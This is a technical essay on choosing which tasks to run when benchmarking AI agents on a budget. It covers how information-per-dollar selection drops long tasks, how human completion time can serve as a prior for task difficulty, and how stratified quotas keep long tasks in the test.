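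Selecting tasks by their estimated discrimination adds another bias. Suppose 40 long tasks all have a true discrimination of 1, but the estimates scatter around it by about 40%. The eight highest estimates would average about 1.8. Because information grows with the square of discrimination, these eight tasks would seem to give more than three times as much information as they do, and the evaluator would report a standard error little more than half the true one.

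A price-sensitive rule makes such mistakes especially likely among the few long tasks it keeps. A 2.6-hour task with a true discrimination of 1 gives 0.027 units of information per dollar. If its estimated discrimination is 1.8, it appears to give 0.086, almost as much as a five-minute task.

Overestimating discrimination can also shift the ability estimate. If an agent passes an easy task 88% of the time, its ability is two units above the task's difficulty if discrimination is 1. An evaluator who believes discrimination is 1.8 would put it only 1.1 units above. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), who survey 119 papers on cheaper evaluation in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, warn more generally that uncertain parameters can affect both item selection and model comparisons.

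### Different tests for different agents

Suppose two agents have the same ability, but one costs ten times as much as the other on every task. The rule ranks the tasks in the same order for both, but the expensive agent runs out of money sooner. With $500, the cheaper agent attempts 150 tasks, including thirty that take a person 2.6 hours. The expensive agent attempts 63, none of which takes a person longer than 16 minutes. The expensive agent's pass rate would be about 93% and the cheaper agent's 78%, even though they are equally able.

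IRT would correct for this if a single ability governed all the tasks. If the tasks draw on several abilities, the evaluator has measured short-task skill in one agent and a mixture of skills in the other. Ling and colleagues also point out that different test paths make results harder to compare directly and to reproduce. When two agents attempt the same tasks, an unusually hard task counts against both, so much of its effect cancels in the comparison, but it doesn't cancel when only one of them attempts it.

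Cost can also make the third premise false. An evaluator may stop a run when its bill gets too high and leave it out of the results. Agents that are stuck often keep spending, so the dropped runs would have failed more often than the rest. Dropping a fifth of the failures, for example, raises an agent's measured pass rate from 50% to 56%. IRT can't correct this, because whether a result is missing depends on what the result would have been. The evaluator can avoid the problem by counting every run that exceeds a stated budget as a failure, but the benchmark then measures what the agent can do within that budget.

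### Predictions beyond the tested lengths

The evaluator can use the 88 short tasks to predict success on an eight-hour task only if she knows how quickly success declines with length. If she treats the example bank's slope (1 unit of log-odds per step in length) as known, she predicts 27% success on the eight-hour tasks, with a range of 20% to 35% at one standard error either way.

If she instead estimated the slope from her 88 results, as METR does for each agent, its standard error would be about 0.54, more than half the slope. Her one-standard-error range for the eight-hour tasks would then be 6% to 67%. The first prediction looks precise mostly because she assumed that the new agent's success rate falls with task length as steeply as earlier agents' did.

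Even the wide range assumes that the curve keeps its shape. If a new difficulty, such as running out of context, appears only after several hours, the results from short tasks would not reveal it.

A related kind of extrapolation, from weaker models to stronger ones, has worked poorly. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) trained question-selection methods on the weaker models in their data and tested them on the strongest 30%. Of the methods that relied on patterns in the weaker models' answers, one did about as well as a plain random sample and the rest did worse. The study used question sets for language models rather than agent tasks of increasing length, but a method that learns from easy tasks to predict results on hard ones faces a similar risk.

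### What the result is for

How much the missing long tasks matter depends on what the result is used for. In the same example, agents A and B both pass 90% of short tasks, and the evaluator predicts that each will pass 25% of long tasks. A would actually pass 40% of them and B would pass 10%.

| Purpose | Conclusion from short tasks alone | Correct conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the two agents | A tie | A is better |
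| Estimate the score on a bank with equal numbers of short and long tasks | 57.5% for both | 65% for A, 50% for B |
| Track training, if B is an early checkpoint and A a later one | No progress | Success on long tasks has quadrupled |
| Check whether an agent can pass 30% of long tasks | Neither can | A can |

**Ranking agents** is usually the safest of these uses because most pairs of agents on a leaderboard also differ in skill on short tasks, but close pairs remain a problem. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed public results to find how many tasks a partial run needs to show which of two agents is better on the full benchmark. The run had to get few comparisons wrong, cover all the groups of tasks, and leave at most a quarter of comparisons undecided.

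AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps, needed 15% of its tasks, and the customer-service benchmark tau-bench needed 25%. SWE-bench Verified needed 90%, and SWE-bench Lite failed the test even at 95%. Ndzomga's high rank correlations fit these results, because a ranking can be right overall while many neighbouring agents are too close to separate. Huang's strictest standard also counts a difference of a single task. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller share of the tasks was enough when one agent had to lead by 5 or 10 percentage points.

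**Estimating a full-benchmark score** is harder than ranking agents, because an error that shifts every agent's score equally preserves the ranking but makes the estimates wrong. An evaluator who trusts the IRT model can use θ to predict the result on each task she skipped, but the prediction depends most heavily on the model's assumptions where she has no results. Ndzomga advises reporting rankings, not raw scores, from a reduced set of tasks.

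**Tracking training checkpoints** suits cheap tests better in one respect. Successive versions of a model resemble each other, so an error shared by all of them cancels when the developer looks only at changes. Song and colleagues suggest using their short questions this way, though their 14 models were released products, not checkpoints of one training run. But training may change how skill on short tasks relates to skill on long ones. A developer who trains a model specifically on long tasks may see no change on short ones, as in the table, and abandon a method that works. Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow when a model's training differs greatly from that of the models they used.

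The skew does the most harm when an evaluator is deciding whether an agent has crossed a **dangerous-capability threshold**, a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. These thresholds often concern work that would take a skilled person many hours, so the rule drops the tasks needed to make the decision. The decision also depends on the agent's absolute level of ability, so a good ranking doesn't help if every agent's estimate is too low. Ndzomga calls his protocol inappropriate when an evaluator needs to make claims about absolute capability.

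Short tasks also barely distinguish agents near a high threshold, because agents that strong pass almost all of them. Suppose the threshold in the example bank is a 60% success rate on eight-hour tasks. An agent with an eight-hour horizon passes 50% of those tasks and falls below the threshold, while one with a 24-hour horizon passes 73% and is above it. On the 88 short tasks, the first would pass about 84 and the second about 87. A couple of accidental failures could hide that difference, even if a single ability determined success on tasks of every length.

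The two mistakes also have very different consequences. If the evaluator wrongly reports that an agent is over the threshold, the developer pays for more tests or unnecessary safeguards. If she wrongly reports that it is under, the developer may release a dangerous system without the tests or safeguards it needs.

Testing an agent directly on long tasks is expensive but affordable. If an agent fails all 29 eight-hour tasks drawn at random from the relevant kind of work, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its success rate on such work is below 10%, at least with that scaffold and budget. At $25 per attempt, this costs $725. The evaluator can skip this test for weak agents, since an agent that fails most short tasks in a field is unlikely to manage the long ones. But passing the short tasks doesn't show that an agent can do the long ones, so the agents that pass, for which the threshold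 matters, still need the direct test.

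## How is human completion time used as a prior for difficulty?

The rule that divides information by cost needs a difficulty for every task in the bank, including tasks that few or no agents have attempted. These are often long tasks, because long tasks are so expensive to run. Even a full set of runs can leave the difficulty of the hardest tasks uncertain. In *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of defensive security work, every agent attempted each of 250 tasks four times. A Rasch model fitted to the results put 66 tasks above the ability of the strongest agent, with a 95% interval of 48 to 78 from refitting the model to resampled data. If no agent has passed a task, the results give a lower bound on its difficulty but no upper bound, and with no other assumptions the estimated difficulty is infinite.

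An evaluator can start with a difficulty prior, an assumption about how hard a task is before any agent has run on it. Human completion time is the obvious basis for this prior because she can collect it without running any agents, and it closely tracks agents' average success across METR's tasks.

### From minutes to a difficulty

She starts with tasks whose difficulty she already knows fairly well from many agents' results, and fits a line to them:

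difficulty = α + β · log₂(human time) + error

Here β is the number of units of difficulty that each doubling of human time adds (a different quantity from the β in METR's curve), and α sets the overall level. The error is the part of a task's difficulty that its length doesn't explain. It averages zero, and its standard deviation, σ, measures how far a typical task lies from the line.

For the example bank of 200 tasks, α = −3.35 and β = 0.6 work well, with time in minutes. They give a difficulty of about −2 for a five-minute task, 0 for a 49-minute task and 2 for an eight-hour task. If σ is 1, the prior for a new eight-hour task is 2.0 ± 1.0. This prior is quite wide, since the range from 1.0 to 3.0 covers the average difficulty of tasks that take from 2.5 to 25 hours.

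Suppose four agents, each with an ability of 0.5, now attempt the new task and two of them pass. On these results alone, the best estimate of its difficulty is 0.5. Each even-chance result supplies 0.25 units of information, so four supply 1 unit and the standard error is 1.0. To combine the two estimates, the evaluator weights each by its precision, which is 1 divided by its squared error:

posterior difficulty = (2.0/1² + 0.5/1²) / (1/1² + 1/1²) = 1.25

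posterior error = 1 / √(1/1² + 1/1²) = 0.71

The task now looks about as hard as a typical 3.4-hour task. An agent with a 2.6-hour horizon, whose ability on this scale is 1, should pass it 44% of the time, compared with 27% under the prior alone.

The estimate lies halfway between the prior and the data only because σ happened to equal the standard error of the data. With the same four results, changing σ changes the estimate a great deal.

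| σ | Posterior difficulty | Weight on human time | Even-chance results needed to match the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.99 ± 0.10 | 99% | 400 |
| 0.5 | 1.70 ± 0.45 | 80% | 16 |
| 1.0 | 1.25 ± 0.71 | 50% | 4 |
| 1.5 | 0.96 ± 0.83 | 31% | about 2 |
| 3.0 | 0.65 ± 0.95 | 10% | fewer than 1 |

With a σ of 1.5, human time is a useful first guess that a couple of results can outweigh. If σ is 0.1, the evaluator would need 400 results on one task before they counted as much as human time, which is more runs than anyone will do of an eight-hour task.

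### What the fitted lines look like

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala et al., 2026) fitted a two-parameter IRT model to results from several benchmarks at once, then compared the difficulties of METR's 170 original tasks with their human completion times. Difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of time (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time.

The fitted line predicts time from difficulty, but a prior has to predict difficulty from time, and a least-squares line can't simply be inverted. Each unit of difficulty multiplies time by 2.26, which is 1.18 doublings, so inverting the line gives 0.85 units of difficulty per doubling. The correct slope is R² times that, or 0.69. For a task seven doublings longer than average, an evaluator who inverted the line would set the prior about 1.1 units too high.

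The same figures give a rough value for σ. If the human times in METR's bank have a standard deviation of four to five doublings, which is plausible for a bank that runs from one second to 30 hours, then σ is about 1.3 to 1.7 on BRIDGE's scale. The units of that scale may not quite match those of the example bank. Human time therefore deserves some weight, but not much once a few agents of suitable ability have tried the task.

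Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible version to METR's current bank of 228 tasks and 26 AI models:

difficulty = f(log₂ human time) + family effect + error

They replaced the straight line with a curve, f, that never decreases. Similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes, share the same family effect, so results on one task also inform the estimates for the others in its family. The spreads of the family effect and the error can vary with task length. The difficulty they report for each task combines this prior with the results of every model that attempted it, as in the worked update.

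Their curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where a line with a slope of 0.6 would add 2.3 units of difficulty. A 30-minute task probably costs more to run than a 2-minute one, so within this interval the selection rule would favour shorter, cheaper tasks that aren't much easier.

To check the fit, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results on each group from the other four. This is a fair test of a prior because the model is fitted without any results from the families it predicts. Their estimates beat a straight-line model on all 12 measures. However, much of the gain came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, so the bend in the curve matters less for today's strongest agents.

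They also found that repeated runs are less informative than they look. If runs were independent and depended only on the agent and the task's length, about 60% of agent–task pairs would have had all successes or all failures, but 83% did. Part of the excess arises because some tasks are easier or harder than their length suggests, which the error term covers. But an agent can also be unusually good or bad at a particular task. The four results in the worked update came from four different agents, so they deserve more weight than four runs of one agent would.

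These fits give little evidence about tasks longer than those in the bank. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect new, longer tasks to follow the same line, and the curve could flatten again or steepen. The prior can also fail outside software. They cite METR's finding that human completion time correlated only weakly with success on video understanding, and a later study that found it a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. σ should also be larger for office work like that in *OSWORLD 2.0*, where many short tasks were hard for agents.

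### How the prior can bring the confound back

A regression of difficulty on task length with a realistic error term treats the two as related but separate. If the evaluator sets σ, the standard deviation of the error, to zero, the model assumes that length fully determines difficulty.

Kwa and colleagues deliberately use the logarithm of human time in place of a fitted difficulty. This is reasonable for a time horizon, because a horizon describes how an agent performs across tasks of a given length in general. They acknowledge that they therefore can't use the Fisher information of individual tasks to design a test. An evaluator who computes Fisher information from their fixed difficulties anyway, assuming equal discrimination, will get the same value for every task of the same length.

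Copying records into a spreadsheet might take a person all day but is easy for an agent. If the task's length puts its difficulty at 2 but the true value is −2, an agent of average ability passes 88% of the time, while the model predicts 12%. When σ is zero, the estimated difficulty stays at 2 however often agents pass. The fit can only adjust the agents' abilities, so it overestimates them.

METR lists letting a task's difficulty differ from its human completion time among the changes it has not yet explored enough to present. It thinks this change is relatively unlikely to move the horizons outside their current confidence intervals. That may well be right, because errors on individual tasks partly average out over the whole bank, but this averaging doesn't help an evaluator who is deciding whether to buy one particular task.

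Human time does more damage if the evaluator also uses it to predict cost. Her score for a task is then

score = p(1 − p) / (c₀ · time^γ)

where p depends on the agent's ability and the task's length, and the denominator depends on the length alone. For a given agent, one number now determines both halves of the ratio. In the example bank, all 40 eight-hour tasks get the same score of 0.008, and all 40 rank below every shorter task. She leaves them out before any agent has tried them. Because no agent tries them, she gets no results that could correct their difficulty and no bills that could correct their cost. Her records will never contradict her assumptions, however wrong those are.

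Suppose the true difficulties of the 40 eight-hour tasks are spread around 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and their true prices are spread around $25 by a typical factor of three either way, independently of difficulty. For the agent with a 2.6-hour horizon, about five of the 40 would then offer more information per dollar than a standard 2.6-hour task. If prices typically varied by a factor of two, only one or two would. Most of the eight-hour tasks would be poor value on this measure, but an evaluator who looks only at length can't identify the few that are good value.

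### Keeping length, difficulty and cost apart

The first part of the remedy is to keep the error term and estimate σ from the data, preferably on task families left out of the fit. This alone won't bring long tasks back. It lowers their scores slightly, because a failure on an untested task may mean that the agent is weak or that the task is unusually hard for its length. For the agent with a 2.6-hour horizon, an eight-hour task supplies 0.197 units of information if its difficulty is known to be 2, and about 0.155 if σ is 1. However, the error term allows later results to change the estimate.

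Even after its difficulty is corrected, a long task can rank well only if it is cheap for its length. In the worked update, lowering the difficulty from 2.0 to 1.25 raises the task's information for this agent to 0.246 units, almost the maximum. But the task costs $25, so it still yields only 0.010 units per dollar, compared with 0.027 for a 2.6-hour task. The evaluator therefore has to estimate cost from what agents spend.

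Human time is a poor substitute for measured agent cost. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions, and that the ratio varies with the model, the task and the set-up. If no agent has run a task, the evaluator may have to start from a regression of cost on human time. This should be separate from the regression for difficulty and have its own error term, because a task that is harder than its length suggests isn't necessarily more expensive too.

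Cost estimates improve much faster than difficulty estimates. Suppose an evaluator expects an eight-hour task to cost $25, give or take a factor of three, and to have a difficulty of 2.0 ± 1.0. An agent with an ability of 1 then passes it for $4. If the cost of repeated runs varies by a factor of 1.34, as in Smékal's experiment, the evaluator's cost estimate drops to about $4.50, give or take a third, but the difficulty estimate drops only to 1.4 ± 0.9. For the next agent of the same ability, the task's score rises from 0.008 to about 0.05, close to the score of a 49-minute task.

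Nearly all of that change comes from the cost of the run, and little from its success. A failed run would have been almost as useful, as long as the agent had made a serious attempt and not given up after a few steps. Long tasks may vary more in cost from run to run than Smékal's did, in which case one run would be weaker evidence. The evaluator also can't update anything until an agent runs the task, and the score alone gave her no reason to arrange a run.

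### How good are the human times?

The prior can be no better than the times behind it, and these are worst for the longest tasks.

Kwa and colleagues use only the times of people who succeeded. In their original data, 236 of the 249 attempts at tasks under a minute succeeded, but only 286 of the 558 attempts at longer tasks did. Some people lacked the necessary expertise. Others may have stopped for financial reasons, because the payment scheme rewarded guessing quickly or quitting early when a contractor could expect to earn more on the next task. The humans' time horizon, computed in the same way as the agents', was about 1.5 hours, even though people were being paid to spend up to eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues regard this figure as artificially low.

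Leaving out failed human attempts is defensible when people fail for reasons that don't affect agents, such as boredom. But if they fail for reasons that also affect agents, such as the task needing a lucky guess, the recorded time is too short. In the example bank, recording four hours for an eight-hour task sets its prior difficulty 0.6 units too low.

The choice of people to time matters more. METR's contractors, who were new to its code, took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. At 0.6 units per doubling, that gap corresponds to 1.4 to 2.5 units of difficulty, at least as much as σ. Contractors' times predicted the agents' results better, so they are probably the right choice for a prior, but mixing them with times for people who know the code is risky. The estimates for SWE-bench Verified assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code, so an evaluator who adds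 those tasks to METR's needs a separate α for them.

Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the human times in METR's current bank are expert estimates, used because measurements were missing or unusable. These estimates are concentrated among the long tasks. As of its January 2026 update, METR had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Together the two figures imply that about a fifth of the shorter tasks have estimated times, compared with 84% of the long ones. In the same update, METR revised the human time estimates of 26 tasks it had used before.

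METR reports that most measured times are accurate to within a factor of about three, and most estimates to within a factor of about four. These errors correspond to roughly 0.7 and 0.9 units of difficulty. A σ fitted to the whole bank already includes the average of such errors. But most of the bank is shorter tasks with measured times, so a single σ is likely to be too small for the long tasks, where the evaluator relies on the prior most. Fitting separate σs for measured and estimated times can reduce this problem.

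Better data would be expensive. The timings for METR's first paper took 2,529 hours of skilled work. Kwa and colleagues assume a rate of about $144 an hour for experts, which puts the total at about $364,000, far more than the evaluator's $500.

### Times inferred from results, and times guessed by models

BRIDGE predicts human completion time from task difficulty, rather than the reverse, without timing people on each new task. Liu and colleagues estimate a task's difficulty from AI models' results, then use the line fitted on METR's tasks to convert it to a human completion time. They checked the method on two benchmarks with some human timing data.

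On SWE-bench Verified, the typical inferred time rose with each band of expert estimates, and the method sorted tasks into the right band more reliably than competing methods. On Cybench, a set of security contest problems, the inferred time was between half and twice the fastest human team's time for 92.3% of the tasks, but the R² was only 0.45. Both figures can hold only if the tasks didn't differ much in length or the few misses were large.

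Liu and colleagues left out every Cybench problem that no model had solved, because difficulty estimates for such problems are unreliable, so the reported accuracy doesn't cover the hardest problems. When they removed half of the recorded results at random, the new difficulty estimates correlated at 0.97 with the old ones. This suggests that scattered gaps do little harm, but it is little evidence about a bank in which the selection rule has removed all results for long tasks.

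An evaluator can use BRIDGE's line to choose α and β, but she shouldn't use its inferred times as a prior for the same tasks. Those times come from agents' results. If she uses them in the regression and then updates on those results, she counts the same evidence twice and becomes too confident.

A language model can also estimate the human time from a description of the work, before any agent has run. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied how people use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had GPT-5 mini estimate how many minutes of active work each request would take an experienced person. To validate the method, they applied it to 1,000 random problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. The estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and at 0.69 with the site's difficulty score.

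A correlation of 0.65 means the estimates account for about 42% of the variation in solve times. That is enough to separate simple problems from complicated ones, which is all Johnston and colleagues claim. But contest problems are short, and the statement contains everything the solver needs. An eight-hour task in an unfamiliar code base may take that long mostly for reasons that aren't in its description.

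The estimates tended to be too long, which Johnston and colleagues attribute partly to the comparison with unusually fast people. Liu and colleagues also found overestimates on Cybench with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, again compared with the fastest solvers. A constant overestimate is harmless in a prior, because α absorbs it. A more serious problem on SWE-bench Verified was that the two models' estimates differed little between the longer time bands. A larger β could spread the estimates out again if the order of the tasks were still right, but no β can separate tasks that a model gives the same time.

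### Other sources for the prior

Expert ratings of difficulty cost less to collect than timings, but they are usually coarse. MLE-bench, which is built from data-science competitions, sorts its tasks into a few difficulty levels, and SWE-bench Verified uses four time bands, the last for everything over four hours. Experts also tend to rate how hard a task is for people rather than for agents. But someone who knows agents well can spot things that timings don't show, for example that an agent could do a day of copying records with a short script.

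A model can also predict difficulty from a task's text. *Agent psychometrics* describes earlier work that turned each task statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and fitted a linear model to predict IRT difficulty from it. Such a model can pick up differences between tasks of the same length. However, it needs past results for training, and *Agent psychometrics* notes that many major agent benchmarks don't publish results for individual tasks. Its predictions also reproduce any flaws in the difficulty estimates used to train it, including those caused by scorers that are too strict.

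*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* standardises difficulty within each benchmark before predicting it, so its predictions show which tasks are harder than others in the same benchmark but not whether one benchmark is harder than another. Human completion time can supply the comparison between benchmarks. An evaluator can put the predictions, human time and an expert's rating into the same regression and check whether σ shrinks on held-out task families.

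The results of older agents are the most direct evidence of a task's difficulty, provided that one accounts for which agents produced them. When Liu and colleagues used a task's plain success rate instead of its item response theory (IRT) difficulty, they substantially underestimated human times on Cybench. They attribute this to the plain average ignoring how capable each model was.

Older agents mostly fail on long tasks, and those failures provide little information about difficulty. Suppose five agents of average ability all fail a new eight-hour task whose difficulty prior is 2.0 ± 1.0. The estimate rises only to about 2.4 ± 0.85, because the evaluator already gave each agent an almost 90% chance of failing. If one of the five had passed, the estimate would have dropped to about 1.7.

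## How can task selection keep long tasks in the test?

Whether the evaluator needs long tasks depends on what she wants to estimate. Choosing tasks by information divided by cost is the right rule for estimating a single ability θ that governs performance on every task. But many people use a benchmark for its average score over all tasks, and to estimate that average she should spend her money differently.

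### Spending for an average score

Pollsters have a similar problem when an interview in a remote village costs far more than one in a city. They divide the population into groups, called strata, sample each one separately, and weight each result by the stratum's share of the population. The evaluator can treat short, medium and long tasks as strata in the same way. If she draws tasks at random within each one, the variance of her estimated average score is

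variance = sum over strata of W²S² / n

Here W is the stratum's share of the benchmark, n is the number of attempts she buys there, and S is the spread of single results, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a pass rate of p. One more attempt in a stratum lowers the variance by roughly W²S²/n². If c is the price of an attempt, each dollar lowers it by W²S²/(n²c). The money is well divided when this figure is the same in every stratum, because otherwise she could gain by moving a dollar from one stratum to another. Solving for n gives

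n ∝ W · S / √c

Only the square root of the price counts, because each further attempt in a stratum helps less than the one before. Under the rule for θ, however, the hundredth short task adds as much information as the first, so the full price counts.

Suppose the benchmark consists of equal numbers of the three kinds of task from the earlier $20 example, and she has $100.

| Price per attempt | Chance of success | Spread S | Attempts | Money spent |
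|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.9 | 0.30 | about 10 | $10 |
| $4 | 0.5 | 0.50 | about 8 | $32 |
| $20 | 0.2 | 0.40 | about 3 | $58 |

She spends 58% of the money on long tasks and gets an average score with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. With the plain rule she would buy 100 short tasks and the agent would pass about 90 of them, although its true average over the benchmark is 53%. She could use θ to predict the missing results, but that works only if short and long tasks measure the same ability.

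She needs only rough estimates of the pass rates in advance, because S stays between 0.4 and 0.5 for any pass rate from 20% to 80%. If she wrongly assumed 50% for all three kinds, her standard error would rise only from 10.3 to 10.4 points. Even buying four of each kind would raise it only to 11.8 points. But she shouldn't assume that the agent fails every long task, because S would then be zero for those tasks. The formula would assign them no attempts, and she would never find out whether the assumption was wrong.

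This allocation is inefficient if she only wants to estimate θ. In whole attempts, $100 buys eight short, eight medium and three long tasks, which supply 3.2 units of information, while a hundred short tasks supply 9. She gives up almost two thirds of the information in case long tasks require a separate skill.

### Quotas and constraints

The insurance is cheaper in the example bank of 200 tasks, where cheap tasks run out. The table shows what $500 would buy under different selection rules for the agent with a 2.6-hour horizon. A dash marks tests with no eight-hour results, which need an IRT model to produce an average score.

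| Rule | 5 min | 16 min | 49 min | 2.6 hours | 8 hours | Standard error of θ | Standard error of average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information per dollar | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 0.22 | – |
| Information divided by √cost | 14 | 40 | 40 | 32 | 0 | 0.22 | – |
| Information per dollar, with at least eight 8-hour tasks | 40 | 40 | 40 | 9 | 8 | 0.24 | 4.9 points |
| Survey allocation | 27 | 26 | 22 | 16 | 9 | 0.27 | 4.6 points |
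| Equal quotas | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0.32 | 5.1 points |

A quota fixes the number of attempts in each length band before testing starts. Equal quotas are the simplest version, but they give the least precise estimate of θ here because $300 goes to eight-hour tasks. Their practical advantage is that the evaluator can draw the tasks once and give the same set to every agent.

The evaluator still has to choose tasks within each length band. If she picks those with the most information per dollar, she will mostly get tasks that are cheap for their length. These may also be easy for their length, which would make the band's measured pass rate too high. To estimate an average score, she should therefore draw tasks at random within each band. She can still select by information per dollar when estimating the agent's ability, θ, because the quota already keeps long tasks in the test.

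A minimum number of long tasks is a looser requirement than a full set of quotas, and it costs very little here. She chooses a value x for each task, 1 to run it and 0 to leave it out, and solves

maximise the sum of I · x

subject to: the sum of c · x is at most $500, and the sum of x over the eight-hour tasks is at least 8

This is a 0–1 linear programme, which standard software can solve quickly for a few hundred tasks. The eight long tasks displace 21 of the 2.6-hour tasks, and the standard error of θ rises only from 0.22 to 0.24. With a $100 budget, however, requiring just two eight-hour tasks uses half the money and raises the standard error from 0.36 to about 0.47.

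Exam designers have used such programmes to keep time limits from hurting some test takers more than others, which can happen when an adaptive exam gives them slower questions. Van der Linden, Scrams and Schnipke (1999), in *Using response-time constraints to control for differential speededness in computerized adaptive testing*, predicted how long each person would need for each question and used those predictions as constraints. Within those constraints, the software chose questions to make the ability estimate as accurate as possible, and it updated the time predictions after every question. They demonstrated the method on questions from a US military aptitude test.

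An evaluator can do the same with money by updating the prices and re-solving the programme after each attempt. For an agent that costs ten times as much as usual, eight long tasks would cost $2,000, so the programme has no solution with a $500 budget. She then knows before spending anything that her budget can't support a claim about long tasks. She should also run the required long tasks early, since otherwise a few expensive runs could use up the money reserved for them.

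### Weakening the discount

Instead of setting a minimum, she could make price count for less:

score = information / cost^w

With w = 1 this is the plain rule, and with w = 0 it ignores price. In the earlier formula for the best success rate, the exponent multiplies κ, the rate at which cost rises with difficulty:

p* = (1 + wκ) / 2

If κ is 1.2, the plain rule has no best task, because an easier task is always better. At w = 0.5 the best task is one the agent passes 80% of the time, and at w = 0.25 it is one the agent passes 65% of the time. A small enough w therefore keeps the rule from selecting ever easier tasks.

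It doesn't guarantee any long ones, however. At w = 0.5, the evaluator still buys no eight-hour tasks with $500. The agent's ability is as far above the difficulty of the 49-minute tasks as it is below that of the eight-hour ones, so both groups provide the same information and she buys the cheaper 49-minute tasks first. She also buys the 2.6-hour tasks before the eight-hour ones, because they are both cheaper and more informative. For any w above zero, she would have to spend $516 on those two groups before reaching an eight-hour task.

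The exponent matters more for a stronger agent. If the agent's horizon is eight hours and w is 0.2, the eight-hour tasks rank first and the evaluator spends the whole $500 on 20 of them. A damped discount makes the test adapt to the agent again, but only strong agents get long tasks. This suits an evaluator who wants to estimate θ and trusts a single scale, but it doesn't help one who wants to know how a middling agent performs on long tasks.

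Choe and colleagues' rule for exams combines such an exponent with the shift in expected response times. The shift controls the spread of testing times and how evenly the exam uses the question bank, and the exponent adjusts the precision. Kern (2017), in *Using Response Times in CAT*, calls this approach a generalised time-weighted criterion. He also notes that no large-scale exam was then using response times as an active part of the test, so the evidence for the approach comes from simulations.

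Adding a fixed amount to every price in the example bank has much the same effect as using a smaller exponent. If the evaluator adds $5 before dividing, the 49-minute tasks move to the top, the five-minute tasks drop to fourth place, and the eight-hour tasks remain last.

To even out use of the question bank, Fan and colleagues use an exam method that controls the discrimination of questions instead of the time they take. The designer sorts the questions into blocks of similar difficulty and ranks each block by discrimination. She then groups the least discriminating questions from every block into one stratum, the next least discriminating into another, and so on. Each stratum covers the full range of difficulty, and the exam works through them from the least discriminating to the most. The method loses some time savings and precision and makes testing times more variable, as Choe and colleagues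 report.

The method corrects the wrong imbalance for agent tasks. Every stratum contains tasks of all difficulties, but the evaluator chooses within each stratum by information per dollar, which favors short tasks. The method also relies on estimates of discrimination, which are worst for long tasks.

### Selecting for a stated target

All of these rules score a task by what it reveals about θ. Krumdick and colleagues instead score a question by how much it would improve predictions on a stated set of target questions. Statisticians call this V-optimality, and it worked best among the criteria the team tried in preliminary experiments. Their model gives each language model several abilities, and the score is

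score = a²p(1 − p) · cᵀMc / (1 + a²p(1 − p) · Kᵀc)

K lists how strongly the candidate question draws on each ability. The vector c equals C·K, where C describes the current uncertainty about the abilities and how their errors are correlated. M sums a²KKᵀ over the target questions, so it shows which abilities matter for the predictions. A candidate scores well if it reduces uncertainty about abilities that the target questions draw on.

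Suppose agents have one skill for short tasks and another for long ones, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the two skills correlate at 0.8. The evaluator can buy $1 short tasks that the agent passes 90% of the time and $20 long tasks that it passes 20% of the time. If she chooses tasks by V-optimal score per dollar and her target set contains only short tasks, she never buys a long one.

If the target set contains only long tasks, she starts with short ones because they are cheap and provide some information about long-task skill. But they can't reduce uncertainty about the part of that skill that is unrelated to short-task skill. After about 55 short tasks, a long task improves the predictions more per dollar, so she switches to long ones. If the correlation between the two skills were 0.95, she would buy about 250 short tasks first.

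This works only if the model has a separate ability for long tasks. With a single ability, M is one number that multiplies every candidate's score equally, so adding long tasks to the target set does not change the ranking. The evaluator also has to know which abilities the long target tasks draw on and how strongly, and she can learn this only from earlier agents that ran them. Because M is a sum over tasks, ten long tasks among 190 short ones will have little influence unless she gives them extra weight.

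### Results from agent benchmarks

The best evidence that strata help comes from Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*. They wanted to predict an agent's score on four versions of SWE-bench from 10% of the tasks. A language model first used the logs of earlier agents to summarise what each had looked at, what it had edited and how it had proceeded. Duan and colleagues used these summaries to refine the difficulty and discrimination of each task in an IRT model. They then sorted the tasks into bins by past pass rate and chose the most informative tasks from each bin, with the number chosen proportional to the bin's size.

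Predicted scores were off by 4.1 percentage points on average. When the team dropped the bins and took the most informative tasks overall, the error rose to 17.6 points. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) fell only from 0.89 to 0.83, so the agents stayed in nearly the same order even though their predicted scores were much less accurate. Leaving the log summaries out of task selection raised the error only to 5.4 points. The bins contributed far more to accuracy than the summaries, although the paper presents the summaries as its main advance.

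Duan and colleagues explain that selecting tasks only for the information they provide tends to favor tasks that are too hard and too similar to one another. This is the opposite of the skew towards easy tasks, and it is consistent with a selection rule that ignores cost. Quotas protect against both kinds of skew.

But variety in difficulty may not be enough. A variant that selected tasks by clustering their pass rates had an error of 17.1 points, almost as bad as using no bins. Two of the four benchmarks had results from only 14 agents, so each round of testing there relied on three or four agents. The team also counted tasks rather than dollars, and the results don't show how many long tasks the method kept.

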